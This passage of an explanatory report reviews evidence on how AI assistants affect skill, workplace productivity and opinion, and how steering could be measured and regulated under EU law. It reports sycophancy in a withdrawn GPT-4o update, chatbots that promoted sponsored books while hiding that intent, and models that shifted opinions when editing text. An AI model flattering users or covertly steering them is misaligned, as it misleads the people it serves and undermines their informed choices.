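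In the largest recent trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 7,200 students whose instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. The researchers randomly chose which classes got the tools immediately and which got them a term later. Results in assessments without AI, mostly supervised exams, improved by 0.32 standard deviations relative to the classes still waiting, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before receiving an answer. Building the tools also made the instructors rethink their teaching, which may account for some of the gain.

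AI tutors can do about as well as human ones over a single hour. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Handshake AI, 2,383 people prepared for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than no tutoring. But the people without tutoring watched unrelated videos, so the study doesn't show whether an AI tutor is better than an hour alone with a textbook.

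Results from the workplace are mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided after working with an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not. The senior lawyers may have known enough to learn from its drafts.

### Asking for explanations or for answers

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers and sorted those with AI by how they had used it.

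| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

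The programmers who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those without AI. But these groups were tiny. People also chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions and would have learned more anyway.

Such comparisons can be misleading, as Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. But people who had access to AI and didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, who had no AI. Neither group used AI, so the people who chose not to use it were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with.

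Experiments that randomly assign how people use the same tool are more reliable. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. Encouraging explanations, hints or note-taking raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations in four and made no clear difference in the other two. Written advice on how to use AI worked in one experiment but not in another, where students pasted in fewer questions and still did no better in the exam.

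In the Chinese data, too, the harm seems to come from handing over the work. Strömberg and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework exceptionally fast and got high marks for it. Users who spent about as long on homework as students without AI lost little.

Thinking through a task before asking an assistant does not always produce the best result. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people who were short of time wrote better essays if they had AI from the start than if they first worked alone. Users may therefore have to choose between doing the current task better and becoming more skilled over time.

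### When it makes sense to lose a skill

Keeping up a skill takes time. Suppose it takes 20 hours of practice a year, the tool fails on two days a year, and a person without the skill needs three extra hours each time. Dropping the skill then saves 20 − 6 = 14 hours a year, so on this view doing worse without the tool is no more alarming than being slow at long division.

Giving up a skill is harder to justify if a failure could be dangerous, as it might be for a doctor, or if other skills depend on it. Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a machine can do both.

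People also need some skill to tell whether the tool is working. Shen and Tamkin worry that programmers who learn with AI will be less able to catch its mistakes, since the largest gap in their study was in finding errors. A tool can also be reliable on facts but consistently favour some options over others. Once users stop working out the options themselves, the argument for dropping the skill holds only if the assistant's advice is balanced as well as accurate.

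### From weaker reasoning to steering

In the earlier example, an assistant listed ways to reduce customer complaints but left out repairing the product. A manager who had first made their own list would have had a good chance of noticing the omission. People who reason less about a question themselves are less likely to notice bias in the answer.

The evidence for this link is indirect. Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy effortful thinking did better when the chatbot was wrong, and such people were somewhat harder to persuade in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Both results compare different kinds of people, so they don't show that offloading makes any one person easier to influence. Both also concern wrong answers, which are easier to catch than slightly slanted ones.

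*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which people continued to reproduce an AI's biases when they later made judgements without it. The experiment doesn't show that they did so because they were thinking less. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), argue that people can rely on AI to form their beliefs as well as to do tasks, and then act on those beliefs and build on them. They do not test this theory.

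No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether offloading reasoning to an assistant makes people easier to steer. Researchers could randomly assign people to an assistant that gives answers or one that gives hints, let them use it for several weeks, and then give everyone the same slanted advice. If offloading has this effect, the people who received answers should move further towards the slant.

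Explanations persuade people as well as teach them. Jones and colleagues' assistant, for instance, changed far more minds in conversation than with a bare answer. A user who asks for explanations may therefore keep more of their skill but give the assistant more opportunity to make a one-sided case. Working out an answer before asking might help with both the loss of skill and the one-sided persuasion, but it would take up some of the time that the assistant saves.

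## What happens to output in firms and economies

Time saved on a task raises productivity only if it leads to more output, or to the same output in fewer hours. Suppose a programmer spends a quarter of a 40-hour week writing code, and an assistant cuts that time by 10%. The programmer saves one hour, or 2.5% of the week. If they spend the hour on a report nobody reads, they produce nothing more of value. If they write more code, but every release has to wait for the same security check, the firm sells no more. And if the firm grows only by taking customers from a rival, the economy may gain little.

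Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note for the US Federal Reserve, give bottlenecks like the security check as one reason why a 10% improvement on a task need not bring a firm a proportional gain. Another reason, according to the economist Alex Imas in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, is that experimenters often train people to use the tool on the task being studied, while ordinary workers have to find out for themselves what it is good for.

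### A 14% gain in customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found one of the clearest gains in a real workplace. They studied 5,179 customer-support agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in software management. Their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it. The assistant raised issues resolved per hour by about 14%, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

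This is stronger evidence than a survey, because the researchers counted resolved issues instead of asking agents how much faster they felt. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved changed little on average, so the agents don't seem to have gained speed by doing worse work. New and less skilled agents gained most, perhaps because the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents. The best agents gained little, and *Generative AI in Action*, which reports a later experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, suggests that AI can even disrupt their work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond first reported their results in 2023, so they tested a much weaker model than today's.

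The 14% applies to the agents and not to the whole company, which can't resolve more complaints than it receives. If the number of complaints stays the same, the company gains by needing fewer hours:

1 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 0.88

The same work takes support agents 12% fewer hours. If they make up a tenth of the staff, the company needs 1.2% fewer hours in total. It benefits only if it cuts those hours or gives the agents other useful work.

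### Pay and hours in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for such gains in official records. In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, such as journalism, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to records of pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and compared changes in pay and hours between chatbot users and similar non-users.

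They found no difference, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots daily or reported large gains showed no effect. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't change their total employment or wage bill either.

But neither pay nor hours measures output. An employee who writes six reports a week instead of five, for the same salary and hours, is 20% more productive, but the records would show no change. Humlum and Vestergaard had no company accounts for the years after 2022, so they couldn't check whether employers had gained. The study therefore shows that chatbots had not noticeably affected pay or hours by the end of 2024, but not whether they had affected output.

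In the survey, 85% of users also reported moving some of the time they saved to other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the task they had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Most of the saved time seems to have stayed at work. Humlum and Vestergaard didn't assess how valuable the other tasks were. An assistant that suggests what to do next could influence that value without changing recorded hours.

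### What workers and executives report

More recent estimates mostly come from surveys. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, ask a representative sample of Americans who used AI at work how many more hours they would have needed that week to do the same work without it. If non-users are counted as saving no time, the answers imply that AI saved 1.4% of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

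By then, 39.2% of employed adults had used AI for work in the previous week, and they had used it during 6.3% of all work hours, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* So people believed that each hour with AI saved them about 20 minutes:

(2.17 ÷ 6.3) × 60 minutes ≈ 21 minutes

The survey is poor at detecting wasted time because nobody can report that AI slowed them down. The possible answers range from "less than 1 additional hour" to "more than 4". People also misjudge how much time AI saves them, as METR found with programmers.

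In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), the same economists used an earlier round of the survey to estimate what the saved time could be worth. Users reported saving 5.4% of their hours, which suggested a productivity gain of 1.1% across the whole workforce. The economists calculated this gain by applying a model of production to people's own estimates, and did not observe the extra output.

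Executives report smaller effects on their firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 89% said AI had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. The average reported gain was 0.29%, but executives expected another 1.4% over the next three years.

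The 0.29% figure is a rough estimate, because executives chose from five broad categories and the researchers counted any gain below 5% as 2.5% and any larger one as 7.5%. An executive whose firm had gained 0.3% might well have chosen "no impact".

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives, who thought AI had raised productivity by 1.8% in 2025. But the executives' answers about how AI had changed revenue and staffing implied a gain of only about 0.4% to 0.8%, depending on the industry.

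| Estimate | Period | What people reported | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | Second quarter of 2026 | Work hours saved | 2.2% |
| Baslandze and colleagues | 2025 | Productivity, judged directly | 1.8% |
| Baslandze and colleagues | 2025 | Revenue and staffing | 0.4–0.8% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Three years to winter 2025–26 | Sales per employee | 0.29% |

Baslandze and colleagues think that revenue takes time to catch up and doesn't yet reflect improvements in quality. Executives may also be overestimating the gains. The estimates come from different people and questions, so they can't show exactly how much of the gain is lost between the worker and the firm. Still, the gains tend to look smaller the closer the measure is to sales.

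### National figures in 2026

American productivity, measured as output per hour outside farming, rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Economists disagree about how much AI contributed. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that its effect on national productivity growth has been small so far. They completed most of their analysis in June, and think the recent improvement mostly reflects changes that began before generative AI spread.

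Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* that analysts at Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship across the economy, but found gains of about 30% in two specific uses. Jason Furman, a former White House economic adviser, thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, according to 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, a Chinese news article. In the same article, the economist Ilian Mihov attributes none of the growth in 2024 and 2025 to AI.

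FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in that sector rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. The sector includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, and employs 1.8% of workers. Its output per worker had already grown by an average of 7.7% a year since 2010, so only about 6 percentage points of the increase are unusual. Some of the increase may also come from selling AI rather than using it. For example, a company that installs new chips in its data centre can produce more per employee even if none of its staff use chatbots.

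If assistants were making office workers much more productive, we would expect productivity to grow faster in industries with a lot of office work. Soto and colleagues compared industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. They found that productivity grew faster in the most exposed industries, but that the trends in all three groups had been fairly steady over time. Most of the gap may therefore predate AI.

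### Work that colleagues have to repair

A user can save time by making more work for other people. Researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp coined "workslop" for "AI-generated work content that masquerades as good work" but doesn't move a task forward, as Fortune (2025) reported. An example would be a polished four-page summary that omits the one figure the reader needs.

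In their survey of 1,150 American desk workers, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, according to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*. Each case took nearly two hours to deal with. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people:

10,000 × 40% × $186 × 12 months ≈ $8.9 million

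However, the two hours include time that people would have spent anyway. BetterUp's own Alex Liebscher says that each case takes only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender hadn't used AI, according to AB magazine's *Stop the workslop*. If the $186 covers the full 1 hour and 56 minutes, the additional cost is about a sixth of the headline figure:

$8.9 million × (20 ÷ 116) ≈ $1.5 million

Even this leaves out any time the senders saved. If a sender saves 40 minutes and the recipient loses 20, the organisation still gains 20 minutes. The survey relies on workers' own estimates, and recipients may blame AI for a document that a colleague wrote badly without it. BetterUp also sells services to employers, so it benefits if they worry about the problem.

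Other surveys suggest that AI creates work as well as saving it. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* describes an academic survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which more than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks. In Denmark, 4% of people who had never used a chatbot at work told Humlum and Vestergaard that chatbots had given them new work. The figure was 10% among teachers who had never used one, largely because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use of AI.

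An assistant's lean towards long answers could add to these costs. Suppose it pads an email with 150 unnecessary words, and the sender forwards it to 20 people. At the reading speed used earlier, 0.233 seconds a word, the recipients lose nearly 12 minutes between them:

150 × 0.233 seconds × 20 ≈ 700 seconds

The sender, who sees only that the email took a minute to write, has no reason to complain about the assistant.

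### What two wasted minutes a day would cost

No study appears to have measured what steering costs a firm or an economy in productivity. We can only calculate what it would cost under stated assumptions. Imagine that an assistant's lean, such as a habit of proposing one more draft, wastes an average of two minutes a day for 100 million workers:

100 million × 2 minutes = 200 million minutes ≈ 3.3 million hours a day

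2 minutes ÷ 480 minutes ≈ 0.4% of an eight-hour day

If 100 million people each work eight hours a day, they work 800 million hours in total, and a loss of 3.3 million hours is 0.4% of that. No individual user would bother to complain about so small a loss, but the total matters to a developer because one change to the software might recover all of it, the equivalent of more than 400,000 full-time jobs.

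The example overstates the number of users. If 39.2% of American workers used an assistant every day and each lost two minutes a day, the loss would be about 0.16% of the country's working time. The Americans in the survey had used AI at least once in a week, and many of them don't use it daily, so the loss would be smaller still.

The general calculation is:

time lost = users × exposures per user × average net minutes per exposure − minutes saved by users' corrections

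An exposure is one occasion when the lean could affect someone, such as an offer at the end of an answer. The minutes are *net* because some offers save time, and an assistant whose useful and useless offers balance out wastes no time on average. A lean pushes most users the same way, so the minutes add up instead of canceling as they would with random errors. Corrections are the minutes people recover by noticing the problem, such as by abandoning an unnecessary slide halfway through.

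For instance, suppose each of 100 million users gets ten offers a day. One offer in 40 leads to ten minutes of unnecessary work, which averages a quarter of a minute per offer. If users would recover a fifth of this by stopping early, the loss is:

(100 million × 10 × 0.25) − 50 million = 200 million minutes

That is again two minutes each. The calculation should also include people who receive the results, such as the 20 readers of the padded email, even if they never use an assistant.

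The formula's estimate is only as reliable as its inputs. Forecasts of AI's benefits have the same problem. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Daron Acemoglu used the same formula as Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel but reached a very different answer because he chose different inputs. Acemoglu expects a productivity gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel expect between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points *a year*. For steering, researchers have some idea of the number of users but have not measured the net minutes per exposure or the share that users correct.

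Output also doesn't fall in proportion to the minutes lost. The firm loses nothing if the programmer in the first example wastes ten minutes while waiting for the security check, but every release may be late if the person who does the check wastes ten minutes. Salaried staff might also make up the time by working later, which keeps output the same but reduces their free time.

### Why national statistics would miss it

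If the lean took hold gradually over four years and the whole workforce lost 0.4% of its time as a result, annual productivity growth would be about 0.1 percentage points lower. Without the lean, growth in the latest year would then have been 2.2% instead of 2.1%, a difference too small to detect with confidence. Statisticians regularly revise their estimates, and revisions to quarterly figures for output and labour productivity have averaged 1.7%, according to slides published by FCSM, a US government committee on statistical methods. For example, officials first put annualised economic growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 2.0% and later cut the estimate to 1.6%, Quartz (2026) reported.

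Better data would not solve the problem, because economists would still need to know how productive the country would have been with a less biased assistant. Comparing industries that use AI a lot with industries that use it little would not isolate the effect of the bias, because the difference would also include all the benefits of AI. The US national accounts don't even have a separate entry for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*.

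Some of the waste might count as output. Soto and colleagues note that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If a consultant spends an hour on an unnecessary appendix and bills the client for it, hours and revenue both rise, and measured productivity may not fall.

### Comparing two versions of an assistant

A company could detect the same loss by randomly giving users one of two versions of its assistant that differ only in the lean. One version might end every answer with an offer of more help, while the other might do so only when the user's request is unfinished. Both groups would work in the same economy during the same weeks, so recessions, revisions and the general benefits of AI would affect them equally.

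The test would need thousands of people. If the time needed for a comparable day's work typically varies by an hour either way, the formula used earlier for one user's tasks gives a typical error of one minute with 7,200 people in each group, so a loss of two minutes would be just large enough to detect. With 28,800 in each group, the typical error falls to half a minute. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so OpenAI could run such a test on a tiny fraction of them.

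Measuring the work would be harder than finding the users. The company can see how long a conversation lasts but not the half hour that somebody then spends on a slide. It would need employers to record when tasks were finished. Because some of the extra drafts may be better, it would also need reviewers to judge the results without knowing which version of the assistant had helped. To include the time that colleagues lose, it would have to give everyone on a team the same version, since people with the less biased assistant would otherwise still have to read their colleagues' padded emails. The test should also run for several weeks, since users may learn to ignore the offers.

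### A loss or a smaller gain

An assistant whose bias wastes some of its users' time can still raise their output. The American survey implies that the average person who used AI for work saved about 5.5% of their hours (2.17 ÷ 39.2), or 27 minutes of an eight-hour day. Suppose that estimate is right and already allows for two minutes lost to the assistant's bias. A version without that bias would save 29 minutes, so the bias reduces the gain but doesn't turn it into a loss.

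Total output would fall only if the waste exceeded everything the assistant saved. Some people and firms can lose more than they gain even when the economy benefits. For example, a teacher who never uses AI may spend evenings checking essays for it. Furman thinks some companies have become less productive for now because they employ many people to work out how to use AI, but that is a cost of learning rather than an effect of steering.

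The two minutes are easy to overlook because most surveys and national studies measure what AI has added compared with not having it. By that standard, 27 minutes is a success, and a developer who never tests a second version cannot know that 29 was possible. The 0.4% is not necessarily trivial either, since it exceeds the 0.29% gain that executives credited to AI over three years.

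## What laws and design changes could limit the steering

An assistant's developer is usually best placed to limit steering, because it can measure a bias that no single user could detect and can change the product around the model. Laws matter most when the developer profits from the bias or has never looked for it.

### Finding and reducing a lean in the model

Before releasing a model, any developer could measure its lean in editing as Tsirtsis and colleagues did, by scoring the opinion in posts before and after the edits. Suppose the shift typically varies by 15 points out of 100 from one edit to the next. The average over 900 edits then has a typical error of

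15 ÷ √900 = 0.5 points

so the developer could detect a lean of one or two points. The test has to include the instructions that the product adds to the model, since a single guideline accounted for most of Grok's lean on X.

When people ask for advice, there is no draft to compare the answer with. The developer can instead send the model matching requests, such as one for the case in favour of a policy and one for the case against it, and check whether the answers are equally thorough and cautious. It can also compare a new model version's answers with the old version's, which would reveal a change in which side they favour even if nobody agreed on what a neutral answer would be.

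Removing a lean is harder than finding it. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested leaned even though the researchers had told them to preserve the writer's meaning. But when the researchers told a model to hold increasingly conservative views, its bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed, so a developer could overcorrect and would need to repeat the test after every change. Removing a lean might also make the tool less useful, because a model trained never to alter the strength of an opinion may do less to enliven dull writing.

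To reduce sycophancy, developers have to change what they reward in training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, that people who tried the new version had seemed to like it, and that it had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release. A developer could instead reward a model for reaching the same verdict on a quarrel whichever side describes it. Some users would like such a model less, since people in the experiments preferred approving replies. Too much of this training could also make the model object when the user is right.

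### Changing the product

In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people chose sponsored books far more often when the chatbot had instructions to promote them than when it only listed them first. This is a good reason to separate advertising from answers, and keeping sponsors out of the model's instructions seems to matter more than keeping advertisements off the screen. Users would lose little from this change, but the company would lose the money advertisers would pay for persuasion.

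The evidence for showing alternatives is weaker. An assistant could display the user's draft beside the edited version, or offer a second plan that starts from a different assumption. But the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study knew what they had originally written and still left most of the AI versions unchanged. A second plan from the same model may omit the same option as the first, and reading alternatives takes time.

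Feedback on accuracy has the best experimental evidence. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to distrust a consistently wrong assistant only if they saw the correct answers. An assistant that plans people's work could show its past estimates beside how long the jobs took. Users would have to record their results, which is a nuisance and raises privacy concerns. Feedback also can't help with questions that have no checkable answer.

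Warnings and labels rely on users to correct for the steering themselves, and they had little effect in the experiments covered earlier. Companies may adopt them instead of more effective measures because they are cheap and barely make an assistant less useful.

### What developers promise

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, including through selective emphasis or omission. When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. It also said it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Anthropic announced the next month that Claude would carry no advertising. Its constitution for Claude rules out influencing people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning.

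Salvi and colleagues' experiment partly tested such rules from outside the companies. Their chatbots ran on leading models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, yet followed instructions to promote sponsored books and to hide that intent. Developers' rules did not reliably prevent a business from using their models to steer its customers.

The experiment doesn't show whether OpenAI keeps its promise about advertising in ChatGPT. An outsider could test that by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a company starts advertising there, and counting how often the answers recommend that company's products. Comparing free accounts with paid ones would be less reliable, because the two may run on different models.

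### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act goes beyond voluntary promises. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits an AI practice that meets four conditions:

1. Somebody puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken".
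4. The decision causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. In the Commission's view, a system can break the ban even if no one intended it to manipulate people. It may have learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rated them highly. But the ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the developer has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

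### Choosing the baseline

To decide whether people would "otherwise" have chosen differently, a regulator needs a counterfactual to compare their decisions with. Tappin points out that the Act doesn't specify one, and he finds no answer in the guidelines, which hint at several. In one passage, the Commission compares people's decisions with those they would have made without the manipulative technique. In another, on deception, it refers to behaviour that would not have occurred without the interaction with the AI system or the deceptive content. It also describes manipulation as leading people to decisions they might not have made if fully aware of the influence.

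The choice of comparison can decide a case. In the invented example of patients choosing a treatment, the biased assistant led to five more poor choices per 100 patients than an even-handed one, but ten fewer than a web search. A regulator could find harm by comparing the biased assistant with the even-handed one, but would find a benefit by comparing it with the web search.

The article's wording favours the first comparison. It requires the *technique* to cause the decision, so the natural baseline is the same assistant without that technique. Otherwise, a developer could add any amount of manipulation to a useful product, as long as users remained better off than before. Courts may disagree. Regulators would probably need the developer's help to test a version without the technique, but they would not have to identify the five patients, because the Commission considers it enough that a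 technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average person in the affected group.

### Which rules already apply

The AI Act entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. However, Tsirtsis and colleagues describe it as not yet in force, and Tappin writes that it became enforceable in August 2025.

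| Date | What began or will begin |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act entered into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on manipulative techniques |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of both, and most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as systems intended to influence votes |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules but kept the February 2025 date for the manipulation ban. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the Act's chapter on penalties began to apply in August 2025, which probably caused the confusion about that date. The Commission's timeline puts the start of enforcement in August 2026.

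Nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will apply the ban. About a year after it took effect, they had announced no action under any of the Act's prohibitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Tappin knew of no major case by mid-2026.

### Duties for models and large platforms

The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, to document how they trained and tested them. Developers who use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model must also assess and reduce its *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale risks to society. Tsirtsis and colleagues think it is unclear whether developers have to test for a lean in edited text, and they think such a lean is unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

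The EU's Code of Practice for these models gives some reason to doubt this. The law firm Arendt's *AI Act* explains that developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. The code lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Its description of manipulation covers strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, including influence that people can't reasonably detect. That would include a company secretly promoting a candidate through its assistant, but probably not an accidental preference for enthusiastic wording, because nobody is pursuing a strategy.

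The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections, public debate and fundamental rights, commission independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. Under the July amendments to the AI Act, these risk assessments and audits are the starting point for assistants that qualify as such platforms or are built into one, as Grok is into X. The Commission supervises these assistants under both laws.

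This would help outsiders carry out audits, which are among the more promising remedies for a lean the developer hasn't looked for or won't admit. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace Grok's lean to one guideline only because X had published its instructions. But access often depends on the companies' cooperation. The same researchers cite a report that all the platforms had withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to support an independent body that would help researchers get data.

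### Does subtle steering escape these laws?

In *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) argue that neither law directly addresses the subtle ways AI can shape opinions by drafting, editing or explaining posts. In their full paper with Tsirtsis, they conclude that introducing such biases is "problematic" but "still legal". They do not discuss the ban in Article 5.

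A lawyer could make a fairly strong case against them from the Commission's guidelines. The ban applies even without intent, and it can cover distorted opinions as well as purchases. One of the Commission's examples of a subliminal technique is drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content. An answer that leaves out an important option resembles this. Accurate information can also mislead if its presentation distorts a decision, as the EU's highest court has held under consumer law. The Commission also considers cumulative effects and the number of people affected when it assesses harm.

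But the same guidelines exclude "minor influence", and the harm to each person must be material and significant. Affecting many people can make a harm more serious, but it can't make a trivial effect on each of them illegal. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because they carry the highest fines. The Future of Privacy Forum also concludes that the threshold is high. So Wachter and colleagues are probably right about a post that becomes slightly warmer. An assistant that wastes two minutes of everyone's day would escape the ban too, however large the total.

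They are less likely to be right about steering that does serious damage, such as when a chatbot manipulates people into ruinous investments. Selling can also break other laws, such as EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading practices that are likely to change an average customer's decision, even if they don't cause significant harm. A shop that secretly told its chatbot to talk down unsponsored books could break that law even though the harm to customers is small.

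The argument about the DSA is more evenly balanced. Wachter and colleagues think judges might want stronger evidence that biased editing affects public debate or voting. But the DSA requires platforms to look for risks before anyone has proved harm, so evidence that the editing leans one way on an election issue could be enough to require an assessment, even if it doesn't justify a fine.

### Who decides what is neutral

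All these remedies face the objection that no wording is neutral. Correcting a bias in an AI's answers means moving them towards some reference point, and whoever chooses that point gains the influence the correction was supposed to remove. A government that chose it could steer people more effectively than any advertiser.

For some tasks, the user or the source supplies the reference point. An edit should preserve the opinion in the draft unless the writer asks for something else, and a summary of a review should keep its tone. The objection is weak for these tasks, although a writer may want to sound more certain than the draft does.

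Developers can sometimes test an assistant's advice for consistency without defining neutrality. If an assistant sides with whichever person describes a quarrel to it, something is wrong even if nobody knows who was at fault. But equal treatment isn't always appropriate. Making the hospital chatbot warn equally often about antibiotics and tests would be the wrong correction, because their risks differ.

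The Commission's description of an informed decision offers another standard. It includes knowing the available options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect the decision. A reviewer could use this standard to criticise an answer for leaving out a reasonable option, without having to say which option is best, though people would still disagree about which options are reasonable.

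Developers have to choose some reference point for contested questions of value, but they can publish it, let users change it, and allow outsiders to measure how closely the answers follow it. For example, basing a health assistant's warnings on a national prescribing guideline is still a choice, but doctors can read the guideline and challenge it.
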